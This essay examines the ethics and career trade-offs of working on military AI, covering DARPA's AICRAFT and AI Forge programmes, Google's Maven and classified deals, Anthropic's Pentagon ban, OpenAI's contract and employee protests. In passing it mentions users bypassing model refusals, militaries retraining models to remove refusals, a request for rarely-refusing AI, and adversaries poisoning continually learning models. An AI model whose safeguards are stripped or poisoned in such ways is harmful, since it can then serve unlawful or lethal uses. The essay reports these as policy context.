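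Accepting some military work and refusing other military work is consistent if the decision depends on what a weapon does, who will control it, and whether it can do what its makers claim. An engineer can ask these questions about a military AI job today and get different answers for a drone interceptor and an automated targeting system. Parnas's distrust of the United States is easier to dispute than his technical argument, because it depends on a judgement about American foreign policy that many of his colleagues didn't share. The employees who have protested against their companies' military contracts disagree among themselves on similar points.

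Bowyer's course material suggests a narrower ground for refusal, which both pacifists and supporters of a strong defence could share. Under the code of ethics of the two main American computing societies, software engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests, and should promptly inform the client if a project is likely to fail. An engineer who refuses to approve an untested targeting model is following her profession's ordinary rules, and she can say so without raising the morality of war.

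Parnas had less to lose by refusing than George did. He was a professor with an international reputation, and the panel was a side job. He expected to lose all his military contracts immediately and was surprised when he didn't. According to his CV, an association of computer professionals gave him an award for social responsibility in 1987. George has a family to support and no job to go back to, so someone in his position needs savings or another job offer before doing what Parnas did.

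Parnas's resignation also had little to do with whether he could be replaced. The panel could meet without him, and the program went on. But he had worked on military software, and his public explanation started an argument among computer scientists that quietly declining the invitation would never have caused. He had secret military clearances, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, but his case rested on general facts about software that he was free to publish. An engineer who leaves a classified AI project because of a specific flaw may not be allowed to tell anyone what it was.

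## Safety research paid for by the military: DARPA's AICRAFT project

In March 2026, a project called AICRAFT offered alignment researchers military funding without requiring them to take a military job. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for engineers to test each researcher's idea for two weeks. Some readers of the announcement were enthusiastic, but one thought it did not belong on an AI safety forum. They disagreed partly about what kind of research DARPA was funding.

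### DARPA and its research categories

The United States created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. DARPA says its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise." Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of its offices, said in a talk that about 70% of the agency's programs used AI in some way by 2024 (Vergun, 2024, *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications*). He said the agency wanted AI that the armed forces could trust to make life-or-death recommendations.

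The Pentagon numbers its research spending by how close the work is to practical use. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. Category 6.1, basic research, covers work to gain fundamental knowledge without a specific product or process in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, covers work on ways to meet a recognised need, but stops short of developing a system. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building components and prototypes and testing them in field experiments or simulations.

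Suppose a researcher wants AI models to detect when a task is beyond their abilities. Studying how a neural network represents uncertainty would be 6.1 work. Working out whether an image-analysis tool could use that signal to refer cases to a human would be 6.2, and testing the warning in a prototype drone would be 6.3.

The three categories together received $18.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 13% of the Pentagon's main research and development budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production received $51.8 billion.

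### What AICRAFT offered

AE Studio, the firm that runs AICRAFT, has about 150 staff and no outside investors. It does software work for clients alongside its alignment research. Its chief executive had been making the case for military interest in alignment for at least a year before the project, including in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025).

AICRAFT is based on the premise that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. The United States has many more machine-learning engineers than alignment researchers, so AE Studio proposed to supply and manage engineers while the researchers gave directions. It would choose six researchers. Each would spend about two hours a week on the project for two weeks and receive $1,000, or about $250 an hour, while the engineers would do at least 60 hours of work.

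Applying took under ten minutes and required a 500-word summary of the idea. Researchers could keep their jobs if their employer let them sign a subcontract with AE Studio. The firm particularly wanted risky ideas with no other support, and it hoped to find early signs of promise or quickly prove an idea wrong. It would recommend the best pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

AICRAFT was a "seedling," which DARPA (2024) defines as a small project of six to nine months that may lead to ideas for larger programs. AE Studio told researchers that taking part, which required four hours' work, might be their most important research engagement of the year because it could lead to government funding for alignment on a much larger scale.

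Applications closed on 27 March, and AE Studio planned to tell applicants its decisions in April. There is no clear public record of whom it selected, what they found, or whether DARPA extended any of the pilots. In late November, AE Studio's alignment page promoted its papers and its work with government but didn't mention AICRAFT.

Papers could still be coming, so the lack of public results doesn't show that the project failed. If the six pilots ran one after another from early May, the last would have ended in late July, and a three-month extension would have lasted until late October. But if a pilot disproves an idea in two weeks, that helps other researchers only if they hear about it.

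### Whether this is just basic science

The critic, who strongly opposed war, compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. They argued that aligning a model to a military makes a dangerous system easier to use. They thought an AI should have moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and obedience to the law. They found the project especially objectionable because they considered recent US actions in Iran and Venezuela illegal.

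One defender replied that AICRAFT was 6.1 research, meaning basic research of the kind that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, funds. The defender said the objection was no reason to stop this project unless the critic wanted all basic alignment research to stop.

That is a fair description of a researcher's work during the pilot, since she wouldn't be building a weapon, but it is less reassuring about what happens afterwards. The official definition that Sargent reproduces ties 6.1 research to "long-term national security needs" and lists guidance and control among the military abilities it may improve. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* summarises one DARPA budget line for basic research, with a request of $360.5 million for 2026. The line includes work on AI assurance, and one of its goals is to explore how new discoveries could serve defence. AICRAFT's money may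 come from elsewhere, but AE Studio also presented the project as a step towards "military-grade AI," so a researcher who joined would have good reason to think a military use was intended.

How DARPA funding compares with NSF funding depends more on whether the results are published than on the budget category. If a researcher publishes a way to detect deception in a model, the Pentagon and a hospital can both use it, whichever agency paid for the work. But if only DARPA and its contractor receive the code and data, the military gets an advantage that an open paper wouldn't have given it.

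A reader asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the government would own the results, and what a participant would have to do before publishing them. AE Studio had promised each researcher a report documenting the results, but no one seems to have answered the questions about ownership and publication. Anyone offered a place in a similar project should get the answers in writing before sharing an idea.

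Another reader asked who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether to expand the program, and which existing paper would have made a strong application. The reader suspected that "alignment" might mean making today's chatbots more dependable, which is a very different aim from controlling AI that is more capable than people. AE Studio answered that it would judge the proposals itself and wanted varied ideas with a large potential benefit, but it declined to be much more specific. Researchers could therefore propose almost anything, but had to guess what DARPA would want to continue.

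### Whether staying away makes military AI worse

A second defender argued that the Pentagon would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped. If those researchers refused, it would use whoever was left, and its systems would be less well aligned. On this view, the critic cared more about avoiding complicity than about the result.

This argument is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's. AE Studio told researchers that the Pentagon has a strong reason to pay for alignment because a military can't deploy a system that has hidden goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. If that is true, researchers who stay away may delay the use of military AI, as the critic wants. If the Pentagon will deploy unreliable systems anyway, researchers who help could prevent accidents, but then its need for reliability is a weaker reason to expect generous funding.

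The AI Now Institute, a research group that is highly critical of military AI and wants a moratorium on it, provides some evidence that armies don't wait for AI to be reliable before using it. It points to Lavender and Gospel, systems that automated target selection in Gaza, allegedly without any validation of their reliability. This example supports the case for military-funded safety research, because it suggests that armies may use unreliable AI if they don't have reliable AI. The Pentagon's cuts to its own test office also suggest this.

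The two claims could also be true of different systems. A commander has good reason to reject an autopilot that crashes her own aircraft, but she may be more tolerant of a system that misidentifies people on the other side, because its errors don't harm her own forces. If so, the military will most readily fund work on faults that interfere with missions, and a researcher who is mainly worried about civilians can't assume that her sponsor shares her priorities.

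AI companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so the defender was too quick to dismiss the critic's call for moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. But AE Studio notes that people get around new models' refusals within hours of release, and a military could retrain a model to remove its refusals. Building a model whose principles survive such efforts would require better alignment methods than anyone has now. The critic's proposal therefore depends on alignment research, though not on the Pentagon paying for it.

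Declining to take part in AICRAFT would probably make more difference than turning down most Pentagon jobs, because AE Studio was looking for ideas that would otherwise go untested.

### Whether safer military AI means more military AI

DARPA expects people to use AI more if it is more reliable. In June 2026 it launched AI Forge, a larger program that it runs with NSF and CAISI, the government testing centre. The program covers interpretability, AI control, and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, says that clear records of how a system was built and changed are "what allows AI to be deployed at scale." NSF hypothesizes that the program will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. These are the hopes of people promoting a program, and nobody has yet measured the effect, but they make it hard to argue that more use would be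 unforeseen.

Much of the same research should also prevent accidents. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for human help when the stakes are high. It wants secure sandboxes, which restrict what an AI agent can do, so that it can't leak secrets from one classification level to another. It also wants ways to trace a failure through a long series of actions, so that people can find the cause and hold someone responsible.

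Some models can go on learning from new data during a mission, which lets an enemy corrupt them gradually by feeding them false information. DARPA has already decided that the operational benefits of such models outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make them secure. Without that research, a cautious officer would have a good reason not to use them.

Some methods have both civilian and military uses. AE Studio's GRAM is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off. A company could switch off the pathogen module for its public customers, while a military laboratory could leave it on for authorised staff. The Pentagon's AI office has rated GRAM "Awardable," which makes it easier for government buyers to consider but doesn't mean anyone has bought it.

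Whether total harm goes up depends on how much use grows and on what the systems do when they work properly. Let *a* be the accidental harm per use and *w* the wrongful harm that people do with a system that works as they intend. If better reliability lowers *a* from *a*₀ to *a*₁ and leaves *w* unchanged, total harm rises only if use grows by a factor of more than

(*a*₀ + *w*) ÷ (*a*₁ + *w*)

The table uses invented numbers. In each row, better reliability cuts accidental deaths from four to one per 1,000 uses.

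| Wrongful deaths per 1,000 uses | All deaths before | All deaths after | Growth in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 times |

If a military mostly uses its systems lawfully, their use could grow a great deal before the extra deaths outweighed the accidents avoided, but if it often uses them wrongfully, even modest growth would make things worse. If the systems save more lives than they take when they work, as air defences might, *w* is negative and wider use could be beneficial.

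So the critic and the defenders disagree partly about the US military, and no alignment result will settle that. DARPA describes AI control as building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which could include an unlawful order. Reliability research can lower *a*, but *w* depends on commanders, courts and voters.

Evidence about *a* and about growth in use would be easier to collect, at least for the Pentagon, but comparing the totals before and after an improvement could mislead. Suppose a unit uses a model to sort 1,000 intercepted messages a month, with an error rate of 2%, and gets 20 errors. An upgrade cuts the rate to 0.5%, but the unit now sorts 4,000 messages and still gets 20 errors, so the extra use seems to have cancelled the benefit. If a similar unit without the upgrade also went from 1,000 messages to 3,000, though, most of the growth probably had another cause, and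 the first unit would have made about 60 errors without the upgrade.

Other signs would be whether officers drop human checks once a model's test results improve, and whether a bad result ever stops a deployment. Outsiders can see little of this now that the Pentagon has restricted its weapons-testing reports. The AI Now Institute adds that nobody can properly assess these systems in the abstract, because a safety claim has to be about a specific use. A two-week experiment on a general model might lead to a useful method, but it couldn't show that a particular targeting system was safe.

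I think reliability research probably both reduces accidents per use and encourages more use, and that the balance varies between systems. A researcher who shares some of the critic's worries would do better to work on tests that can reveal a reason not to deploy a system than on methods that mainly improve its performance.

### A career or occasional contracts

AICRAFT doesn't pay enough to live on. A researcher would need 15 pilot projects to match the stipend for a 12-week MATS fellowship. But she gives up little by taking part, since she chooses the idea, keeps her job, and can turn down the extension if she dislikes how the work is going.

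AI Forge offers far more money. In a letter included in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA program manager Matthew Marge gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to a year. The people who shared the letter with alignment researchers said they hoped alignment research would be used in military applications. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, plus computing. By late August, 129 institutions had joined, but no projects were under way.

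Only US universities and military academies can apply, and each may submit one proposal per round. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of her time on the project. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, so the rules are less restrictive than those for most Pentagon jobs. GovSignals also says that projects should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which largely answers the ownership question AICRAFT left open.

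An AI Forge award is a large grant for a professor, but it may give a postdoctoral researcher only a one-year contract, and it covers perhaps a fifth of a doctoral student's five-year degree. New rounds should open about every six months, though a team can't count on winning again. DARPA's basic research budget also includes a Young Faculty Award, and some academics could build a career on a series of such grants once a university employs them.

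DARPA also runs contests. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams competed for millions of dollars in prizes by building systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also participated. Civilians rely on much of this software too. This is some of the easiest military-funded AI work to defend, but prizes are an even less dependable income than grants.

The lasting jobs are mostly with contractors and universities. AE Studio was hiring alignment researchers and engineers in November. It founded the AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that works with US government research programs, including DARPA's. However, the foundation lists the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic among its funders. An employee of either organization could work on military funding one year and civilian funding the next, so before accepting a job, an applicant should ask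 who pays for the project and whether she can move to another if the Pentagon takes it over.

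## When an AI company takes military contracts: Google in 2018, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026

An engineer who turns down every military employer can still end up doing military work, even without changing projects, because a civilian company can sign a military contract after she joins. Google employees discovered this in 2018, and staff at several AI companies faced the same situation in 2026.

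### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven used AI to analyse video from the Pentagon's drones. Analysts had more footage than they could watch, so the software picked out objects they might want to look at, such as vehicles. Google supplied some of the AI. This was a small technical step from its civilian products, since a model that finds cars in holiday photos mainly needs different training images to find them in drone footage. An analyst could use this information to keep a convoy away from a crowded market, or pass a car's location to someone planning a strike.

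In 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google shouldn't be in the business of war, and several resigned. Google then abandoned the military project they were protesting, as International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recounts. It also adopted AI principles, including a pledge to avoid building weapons or surveillance technology. According to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026), the principles limited only certain military uses. Employees therefore had no promise that Google would avoid all military work.

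Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that attributed the decision to global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision. An employee who had joined in 2019 because of the pledge could do little about it, because the pledge was part of a published statement of principles, not a contract with staff.

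Ten months later, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026, Google supplied the Pentagon's three million staff with AI agents for unclassified work.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's ban

Anthropic had worked with the military for some time, although it is often described as the company that refused to. The AI Now Institute notes that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir that let US defence and intelligence agencies use its models. It was also the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks. The armed forces used its model Claude to sort data and identify potential targets, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post report reprinted in News India Times.

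The dispute was about which uses Anthropic could forbid. In its court filings, Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, then insisted that September on "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives this chronology.

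The Washington Post described the two limits as a clause Anthropic had tried to add to its contract. Both accounts could be accurate, because if the Pentagon wanted new terms without the old policy, Anthropic would have had to write its remaining limits into them. But by Anthropic's account, it was giving up restrictions, which makes it harder to accuse the company of surprising the Pentagon with new ones.

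Anthropic refused to drop the last two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

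Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. One law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that it didn't apply to a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and set aside the designation based on it. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law depended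 on what Anthropic did, not why.

Under this reasoning, the Pentagon can now treat ordinary safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as a reason to exclude a supplier. Anthropic argues that the ruling would presumptively cover every government contractor. A company that depends on defence money might be more reluctant to let its safety team add refusals, though nobody has yet documented a case.

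Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. But three successes don't show how many similar requests failed, and appeals courts rehear very few cases.

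By late November, the full court hadn't announced a decision, and the ban on Claude in Pentagon work still applied. This ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep buying from Anthropic's competitors.

For now, the Pentagon is less likely to use the work of a safety researcher at Anthropic than that of one elsewhere. But the dispute offers little reassurance to a researcher who objects to all military work. Anthropic objected to two uses and was willing to permit the rest, so its military work could resume after a settlement.

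### OpenAI's classified contract

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. The company then made a deal with Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons, and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025.

OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after both a meeting of its staff and Trump's order to end Anthropic's contracts (Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of some military work, but the Pentagon had a substitute the same day. Switching still took work, since staff and contractors had to remove Claude from systems they had built around it.

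OpenAI said its contract protected against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, which sounds much like what Anthropic had asked for. In *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Glover (2026) reports that critics doubt the protections would hold under existing laws and policies. A limit that only repeats current law weakens whenever the law does, and until then the government's lawyers are the first to interpret it. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, which the Pentagon found unacceptable. The two companies may have disagreed more about who should be able to prevent harmful uses than about which uses were wrong.

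Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was renegotiating it (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The change would rule out "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals" (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*). That wording protects Americans but gives an OpenAI engineer in London no assurance that her neighbours won't be surveilled.

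On 7 March the robotics manager announced that she had resigned over the agreement. OpenAI has given no public sign since then that it intends to withdraw.

### Google's classified agreement

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. Many of the signatories worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. They pointed out that Google's staff can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so if the Pentagon used Gemini for something terrible, Google might never know and couldn't stop it.

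Google signed a classified agreement within hours. It lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" but excludes autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight." Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

Google's limits appear weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans at all, whereas Google's terms seem to allow it if a person oversees it. How much protection that provides depends on what the person does. An officer who approves 500 of a model's recommendations in an hour has about seven seconds for each, and this might still count legally as human oversight.

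Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. On 1 May, the Pentagon listed Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October. She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and arms manufacturers.

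Liguori's case differs from that of someone who works on Gemini itself. The Pentagon had no obvious use for her grid software, and she left because she no longer wanted to be part of the company. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning may improve it for both students and military planners, even if her job stays the same. Liguori also told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good, so cancelling the contract probably wouldn't have been enough for Google to keep her.

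In June a Google director also quit, saying that management had lost its moral compass and that the decision to leave had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Google says it oversees its public-sector work, and it hasn't announced any plan to end the agreement.

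### What the protests changed

The table shows what management did after each protest, and whether the protest is likely to have been the reason.

| Protest | What followed | Did the protest cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: about 4,000 signatures, several resignations | Google left Maven and made its weapons pledge | Very probably |
| OpenAI, late February and early March 2026: public criticism | Altman promised to change the contract | Probably, but employees' share is unknown |
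| OpenAI, 7 March 2026: a manager resigns | No known change | No known effect |
| Google, 27 April 2026: more than 600 signatures | Google signed the same day | No known effect |
| Google, June to October 2026: several resignations | The agreement continued | No known effect |

The Maven protest is the clearest success, because Google soon did what its employees asked. But the protest had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon. Other suppliers continued Maven, and Google was back in military AI within seven years. The protesters may still have delayed the project, and people who didn't want to work on it didn't have to for a while.

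It is harder to say who caused OpenAI to change its terms. Altman had announced the change by 3 March, so the robotics manager's resignation four days later can't have caused it. Customers were also threatening to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and OpenAI could easily have been more worried about them than about its staff.

Several things could explain why Google's employees achieved less in 2026 than in 2018. They collected about a seventh as many signatures from a much larger workforce. Their letter arrived on the day of the signing, when the terms were probably settled. Google had already removed the pledge, so employees could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rules. Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most.

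80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI staff with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" by raising concerns about the company's political activities. That may be right, but it is weak evidence that staff could get the company to give up a Pentagon contract, because a company can change its political activities without losing a large customer.

Resignations can also have effects that are hard to see. Losing a specialist can delay a project, as apparently happened with the Pentagon's Advana platform, and Google wouldn't have to announce the delay. Because Liguori's own work wasn't secret, she could also explain her reasons in public, as Parnas did in 1985.

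A union might give employees more influence than resigning individually would. Some of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, and Liguori discussed unionisation with Biddle as a form of dissent. A recognised union could try to negotiate a written right to refuse military projects, so that employees wouldn't have to resign to avoid them. Google hasn't announced such a right.

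### Whether 80,000 Hours should list OpenAI jobs

The day after OpenAI's February deal, Nick (2026), a member of an online forum for effective altruists, called on 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job from its job board and change any articles recommending work there (*OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*). This revived the demand Raymond Arnold made in 2024.

One supporter quoted 80,000 Hours' own list of the ten most harmful jobs, which ranked weapons research sixth. The comparison is loose, because a security engineer who stops thieves from copying OpenAI's models isn't designing a weapon. It would better fit an engineer who adapts a model for military planning. One reason the list gave for including weapons research was that both sides eventually get new weapons, which could also be true of military AI.

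Another commenter replied that the case for working at OpenAI had never depended on trusting the company. The commenter argued that OpenAI had a good chance of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so it was important for the company to have a good safety team.

That argument holds only if OpenAI is likely to build such a system and its safety team can make the system safer. The Pentagon contract has little effect on the first condition, and its effect on the second is unclear. A fault in a model that officers rely on could do more damage than a fault in a homework assistant, so fixing it matters more. But safety staff can't correct problems they never hear about, and most of them won't be able to see what happens on a classified network.

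A critic replied that he had never seen this argument on any organisation's website. If it was the real reason for listing the jobs, he wanted 80,000 Hours to say so openly, and to warn applicants that OpenAI had repeatedly proved untrustworthy and that working against an employer's aims would be exhausting. He was only partly right that the argument was missing, because 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) had already argued that people in certain jobs could reduce risk even if their company was making the world more dangerous overall.

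Another commenter thought that only people with proven emotional resilience and a talent for building alliances should go to OpenAI, and that most machine-learning engineers didn't fit that description, though he admitted he was generalising. 80,000 Hours asks for some of the same qualities, including a lower than average sensitivity to social pressure and a readiness to leave.

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI jobs on its board. On 13 March it listed 30, all in safety, policy or security. It warned readers that it had concerns about OpenAI's record on safety and recommended almost no jobs there. It added that OpenAI might create human-level AI within a decade, in which case safety and security work at the company could be extremely important. This is close to what the critic had wanted it to say, though it's unclear whether 80,000 Hours wrote the warning in response to him.

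In July 80,000 Hours made a larger change to its job board, but not the one critics had asked for. It stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it expected AI to transform the world soon (80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026)). That expectation gives it more reason to keep filling safety jobs at OpenAI. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which advertised the Carnegie Mellon posts, also listed an OpenAI alignment job in June.

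The weakness in 80,000 Hours' warning was that it didn't cover military work. Its guide to frontier companies hadn't had a major update since August 2024, before any of the 2026 agreements. Someone with a strong objection to military work could read the warning, decide she could tolerate OpenAI's safety record, and apply without learning about OpenAI's military contract. 80,000 Hours could have told her about it in one added sentence and still left the decision to her.

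### What to check before signing

Published use policies are easy to check, but companies can easily change them. During the 2024 argument about the job board, one participant pointed out that OpenAI had never promised anyone to avoid military work and had only changed who could use its product. Most use policies are similar, so an applicant should not treat one as a commitment to employees. She can compare archived versions to see which limits the company has dropped, and she should ask whether government customers have separate rules, as they did for Claude.

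She can learn more from existing contracts, because a company that already sells to the armed forces can extend the work quietly. Google's classified agreement amended an existing contract. A search might have turned up Nimbus, which The Intercept had reported on in 2022, the year before Liguori joined, but it could not have revealed an agreement that Google signed in 2026. It is therefore worth asking a recruiter whether the company sells to any military, directly or through a partner such as Palantir, and whether it would tell staff before the terms changed.

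A right to decline projects is most useful if it is in writing and gives some indication of what happens after an employee declines. "You can always talk to your manager" helps little if the manager leaves. A better promise is that the company will try to move her to other work at the same pay. Even this does little for someone who works on a general model, because she may have no separate military project to decline. She could instead ask whether her team ever makes special versions for government customers. In September, The Intercept, which also published Biddle's interview, reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. If OpenAI agreed, the people who train its models to refuse harmful requests might be asked to help make a version that rarely refuses them.

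She should also check that the offer is for the job she wanted. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other positions.

Whistleblower laws generally protect employees who report lawbreaking or serious danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for some staff at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. But an employee who thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is wrong probably has no protection if she criticises it publicly. If her concerns involve classified information, she would have to report them through official channels, and going to a journalist could be a crime. Before joining a company, she can ask for its internal reporting policy and any agreement she would have to sign when leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' financial interests to get them to promise not to criticise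 it.

Employees usually earn equity, meaning shares or options in the company, over several years, which can make leaving very expensive. An engineer might get $800,000 in shares over four years, with nothing until the end of the first year and equal monthly amounts after that.

| When she leaves | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| After 11 months | $0 | $800,000 |
| After 18 months | $300,000 | $500,000 |
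| After 36 months | $600,000 | $200,000 |

If the company announces a military contract in her eleventh month, waiting five more weeks would get her $200,000. Most people would wait, and many would then find a reason to wait for the next payment too. If the share price has tripled, so have these amounts. People call this arrangement "golden handcuffs." Keeping shares after she leaves can also limit where she works next, because a government institute or independent testing group may not want to hire someone with a financial stake in a company it examines.

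People on employer-sponsored visas have even less time. In the United States and Britain, they usually have about 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor, change their status or go home. A safety fellowship that takes applications once a year won't help them, so they would need another offer before they resigned.

The best time for an applicant to decide which contract would make her leave is before she has shares to lose. She can write down her decision and keep enough cash savings to live on through a job search as long as her last one.
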